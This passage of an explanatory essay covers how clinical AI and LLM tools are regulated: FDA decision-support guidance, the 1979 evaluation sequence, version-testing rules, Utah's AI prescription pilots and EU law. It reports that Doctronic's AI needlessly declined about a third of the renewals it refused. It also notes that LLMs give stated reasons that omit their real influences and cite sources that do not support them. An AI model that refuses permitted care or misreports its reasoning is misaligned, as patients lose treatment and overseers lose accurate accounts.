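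The FDA's reading of these conditions has caused years of argument. Its September 2022 final guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a regulated device. McCarty wrote in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (2026) that the 2022 version "set a dismal record for pushback". The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The agency's page for the current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and the consultancy Innolitics provides a transcript in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

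The main change is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is weaker protection than an exemption, because the FDA still thinks such software fails the third condition and could later decide to enforce the rules. The position on urgent decisions remains unclear. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording under which software for such decisions automatically failed the third condition, but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight.

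The guidance does not bind companies, but it describes what the FDA expects an exempt product to give the doctor:

- its purpose, the professionals it is for and the patients it covers
- the information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the method, the data and the results of validation studies, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their patients
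- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

A company does not have to send any of this to the FDA before selling an exempt product. Nobody at the agency checks whether the company has validation results or whether they are good.

### Would MYCIN or an LLM qualify?

One of the FDA's examples of software it would not regulate as a medical device is a program that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. MYCIN did almost the same thing, and doctors could read its rules. But the FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Bacterial meningitis can kill within a day or so, so MYCIN would probably count as a device when used to advise on it.

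An LLM that reads only text, including typed laboratory results, meets the first condition for exemption. If it interprets a photograph of a rash, an ECG trace or a stream of glucose monitor readings, that function is a device. The same assistant can therefore be exempt when answering one question and regulated when answering another.

The third condition excludes advice to patients. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although it leaves some low-risk kinds alone under other policies. General assistants mostly avoid FDA regulation for a different reason, which is that a device must be intended for a medical purpose and their makers deny that intention. Oddly, a small company that sells a diagnostic tool to heart specialists has to work through four conditions, while ChatGPT, which answers far more medical questions,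 may face none of them.

For an LLM sold to doctors, the fourth condition is the hardest to meet, and whether the LLM meets it depends on what "basis" means. If it means the process that produced the advice, an LLM cannot meet the condition, because its stated reasons may omit what actually influenced it. "Basis" could also mean the evidence that supports the advice. A doctor can check a recommendation against a guideline and the patient's facts without knowing how the program works internally.

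In one of its examples, the FDA would exempt software that lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria and reports missing data. An LLM could produce all of this. But the agency would regulate a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. One reason is that doctors could not tell which variables had influenced the recommendation. Most LLMs would fail by that standard. In another example, software that ranks treatments for depression does not qualify for the exemption because it does not give doctors the full reports of the studies it relies on, or identify the studies that best match the patient.

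An LLM product is most likely to qualify if it serves only clinicians, avoids images and urgent decisions, offers options, and links every claim to a document the doctor can open. The cancer system described earlier, in which an LLM reads the record and ordinary software applies published guidelines, comes closest. Products that only cite sources are less likely to qualify because models often cite sources that don't support their claims. An LLM's developers would also struggle to describe its training data well enough for doctors to judge whether the data represent their patients, although the developers could publish test results for each kind of patient.

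Even when a product meets all four conditions, its safety depends on the doctor's review. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to regulate software for urgent decisions, where a doctor has less time to think. But the doctors in the planted-error experiments accepted wrong advice even though they were not treating emergencies. The act's conditions cover whether a product is meant to enable review, but not whether doctors actually review its advice.

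### The test sequence of 1979

The exemption lets a company skip the question of how well its program works. Szolovits and Pauker had tried to answer that question in 1979, when they complained that there were no generally accepted criteria for showing that a program was safe and effective. This left both designers and doctors with ethical and legal doubts. They proposed a series of tests, each of which a program would have to pass before it went on to the next:

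1. *Typical cases.* The developers run the program on a set of standard cases.
2. *Search for inconsistencies.* A second computer program searches the first systematically for contradictions.
3. *Retrospective comparison.* The program and unaided clinicians handle the same past cases.
4. *Prospective use under supervision.* The program advises on current patients, and experienced clinicians read every suggestion to make sure that there are no gross errors.
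5. *Controlled trial.* Researchers compare the program with unaided clinicians on new patients. Here, as in the retrospective comparison, the judges should preferably not know whose decisions they are rating.
6. *Health outcomes.* As part of this final phase, researchers measure whether patients are better off.

Szolovits and Pauker compared the early steps to animal tests of a new drug, and said nobody should run a controlled trial until those steps had shown the program to be safe. They also warned that doctors in a trial may do better because they know someone is watching, so a trial needs a comparison group that researchers watch just as closely.

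Testing of MYCIN went as far as the third step, with its blinded meningitis study. Researchers have taken LLMs through the first step many times, using exam questions and written cases. The second step needs a new method for LLMs. In a rule-based program, a checker can look for two rules that draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. The Stanford group built one for ONCOCIN that also listed combinations of conditions no rule covered. An LLM has no rules to compare, but a program can give it the same case in many forms and flag answers that change when they should not. Omar and colleagues did this by varying only the patient's social identity.

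The third step has become routine, with studies like the one that compared Dr. CaBot with experts at case conferences. There is less evidence from the later steps. The trial at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya involved real patients, but most products that doctors use every day have had no such trial. They went from tests on written cases to hundreds of thousands of users, with supervision left to whichever doctor was reading the answer.

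### The rule for new versions

The whole sequence rested on the principle that each new version of a program should still correctly handle every case that an earlier version handled correctly. Developers would add the test cases to a permanent collection and run each new version through all of them.

This suited expert systems, in which a new rule could interfere with old ones without anyone noticing. It was also less strict than it sounds, because MYCIN gave the same answer each time it received the same facts. In 1995, Sotos asked whether a company that changed 40% of its program's rules should lose an expensive rating. That percentage has no meaning for an LLM, because a developer that trains a new model may change every one of its billions of internal numbers, and nobody can say which medical abilities the change has affected.

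Suppose the collection holds 1,000 cases, of which the old model got 900 right and the new one gets 950 right. The new model might solve 870 of the 900 cases that the old model solved and 80 of the 100 that it missed. The new model is clearly better overall, but it breaks the rule 30 times by missing cases that the old model solved. A regulator who rejected it would be harming patients if those 30 cases were mild rashes, but would be right to reject it if they included a brain bleed.

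The randomness in an LLM's answers causes another problem. Suppose a new model answers each of those 900 cases correctly 99.9% of the time. Its chance of getting all of them right in a single run is 0.999 to the power of 900, or about 41%. At 99% per case, the chance falls to about one in 8,000. If applied literally, the rule would reject nearly every new model, and would sometimes pass a model on one run and fail it on the next.

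A workable pre-release test would separate dangerous errors from minor ones. In minor cases, the new model would have to do at least as well on average as the old one. In cases where a wrong answer could kill, it would have to answer correctly many times in a row. If a model makes no mistake in *n* independent attempts, its true error rate is probably below 3/*n* (a standard approximation with 95% confidence). Evaluators would therefore need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that a model misses a given emergency less than once in 1,000 times. They would word the patient's story differently each time, and a computer could run all the attempts in an evening.

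Maintaining the collection of test cases takes more effort. The cases must stay secret, or a developer may train the next model on them and get a perfect score that doesn't show how well the model handles new cases. Correct answers also become outdated, as many of MYCIN's did, and a model that still gave them would pass a test that hadn't been updated. Specialists would have to review the answers regularly, and they would often disagree.

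The later steps of the sequence, supervised use and controlled trials, take months or years, which is too slow to keep up with new LLMs. Computers can repeat the first three steps in days, apart from the scoring. The models in the Oxford study were already obsolete when the results appeared. If each new model needed its own trial of health outcomes, its successor would appear before the trial ended.

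Regulators can respond by approving a method of updating instead of a single version. Since 2022, US law has let makers of regulated devices describe planned changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass, and then make those changes without a new review. Regulators can also require a medical product to stay on one version of a model until the next version has passed testing. A hospital can do this itself if it runs a model whose weights it can download, but a hospital that rents a model has to rely on the company to keep the old version available.

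### Utah's pilots

Utah has gone furthest in replacing the doctor's check with evidence about the program. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it can suspend particular state rules for one product for a limited period, together with the agency that normally enforces them. The state calls this regulatory mitigation and says it is not an endorsement.

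The first medical pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although its title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a treatment. The list of about 190 eligible drugs excludes controlled substances but includes blood thinners such as apixaban, whose safe dose can depend on kidney function.

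Other companies followed. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes a March 2026 agreement with Legion Health covering maintenance drugs for psychiatric patients. In October, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that adult patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. It also reports the company's claim that no other US state regulator has authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a fourth company, August AI, also has a pilot, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment.

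In both the Doctronic and the Nolla pilots, physicians' control loosens in stages.

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (first acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve each prescription before it is issued | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two physicians judging independently |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
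| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Conditions for loosening | Consistent safety; the proposal names measures but sets no pass marks | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written approval from the state |

The first stage matches Szolovits and Pauker's supervised use almost exactly. For the steps before supervised use, Doctronic's proposal relied on a company study of 500 online consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time, and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time.

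Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. The department was right about the pilot's current safety, but it did not address the board's concern about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing every renewal, which is what the pilot exists to test.

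### What the early results show

Results from Doctronic's first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

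Out of every 100 requests, the AI approved 72, and physicians questioned six or seven of those approvals. It sent the other 28 to a human, about nine of them unnecessarily. Most of its apparent errors were therefore overly cautious. The State of Utah told the board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk.

The 97% figure is less informative than it looks. A second physician examined a case only if the first had doubts, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first physician carelessly approved a bad renewal, nobody looked again. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent evaluation. How a regulator counts agreement can affect whether a company moves to the next stage. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% target if only the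 first physician's opinion counted, but would meet it if both opinions were combined.

A reviewer also sees only what the AI has collected. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use, and that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If the AI never asks about a new symptom, the physician who reads its notes will not know to ask either, and the two will agree. Detecting these omissions would require some patients to speak to a physician who has not seen the AI's notes.

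These reviews cover too few patients to reliably detect rare dangers. By the same approximation as before, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the true rate is probably below 1.2%, and 100 acne prescriptions would show that it is below 3%. For Doctronic's 1,250 reviewed patients, the limit would be about one in 400. Detection slows further once physicians read only a sample. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, physicians who read 10% of renewals will see a dangerous one, on average, once in every 10,000 renewals, and those who read 5% will see one in every 20,000. Reports from pharmacists and patients may reveal some errors sooner.

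The agreement does not include a controlled trial. Doctronic argues that the pilot is needed because people miss doses when renewing a prescription is a nuisance, but its proposal measures approval rates, agreement, escalations, satisfaction and speed. None of these shows whether patients take their drugs more reliably or stay healthier. The state could find out by randomly assigning people who ask for a renewal to the AI or to the ordinary process, and comparing missed doses and hospital visits.

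Progress through the stages also depends on the number of patients, regardless of changes to the software. Doctronic promises regular updates in its proposal, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Tuning would make the system somewhat different from the one physicians checked. Under the 1979 rule, the tuned system would first have to get all the earlier cases right again. This test would be easy to arrange because the agreement requires the company to log every decision.

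The state can also cancel a pilot at any time, and patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that its AI's output causes. News From The States reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers who tried to trick Doctronic's system had found potential weaknesses.

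The pilots have moved far from competent human intervention. A renewal still carries a prescriber's name, but in one clause Utah promises not to discipline a provider who relies on Doctronic's AI, appears only as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. In the last stage, the named prescriber may not have seen the prescription.

Utah cannot waive federal law. Software that makes decisions for patients does not fit the 2016 exemption, and Nolla's analysis of face scans would also fail the exemption's first condition. But the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. The only government body testing whether a machine can prescribe without a doctor is therefore a small state office charged with both encouraging innovation and protecting the public.

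### The European Union

The EU has never exempted software on the grounds that a doctor judges its output. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, covers any software whose maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Software that supplies information for these decisions belongs at least to Class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation must assess the maker's evidence before sale. MYCIN's advice on meningitis would probably put it in Class III, which has the strictest review, although it closely resembles one of the FDA's examples of software to leave alone. Some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply.

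The EU's AI Act treats AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment as high-risk and adds requirements for it. Makers must document their data, keep logs and design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias and override it. The act thus requires human oversight in addition to testing, whereas in the United States oversight can replace testing. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the maker specified the change in advance.

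These requirements have not yet taken effect. The act set a date of 2 August 2027 for medical devices, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In the spring of 2026, both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to medical devices, after device makers complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws. If that passes, the Commission would have to write any such requirements into the device rules.

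General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT come under a separate part of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data, and give information to companies that build on their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks, limit those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

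None of this requires anyone to check whether a general assistant gives good medical advice. The duties on large-scale risk are aimed at dangers such as help with biological weapons. A company that turns a general model into a diagnostic product takes on a device maker's duties and has to prove that the product works. If the same model answers the same question in an ordinary chat window, and its developer says it is not for medical use, Europe's device rules do not apply.
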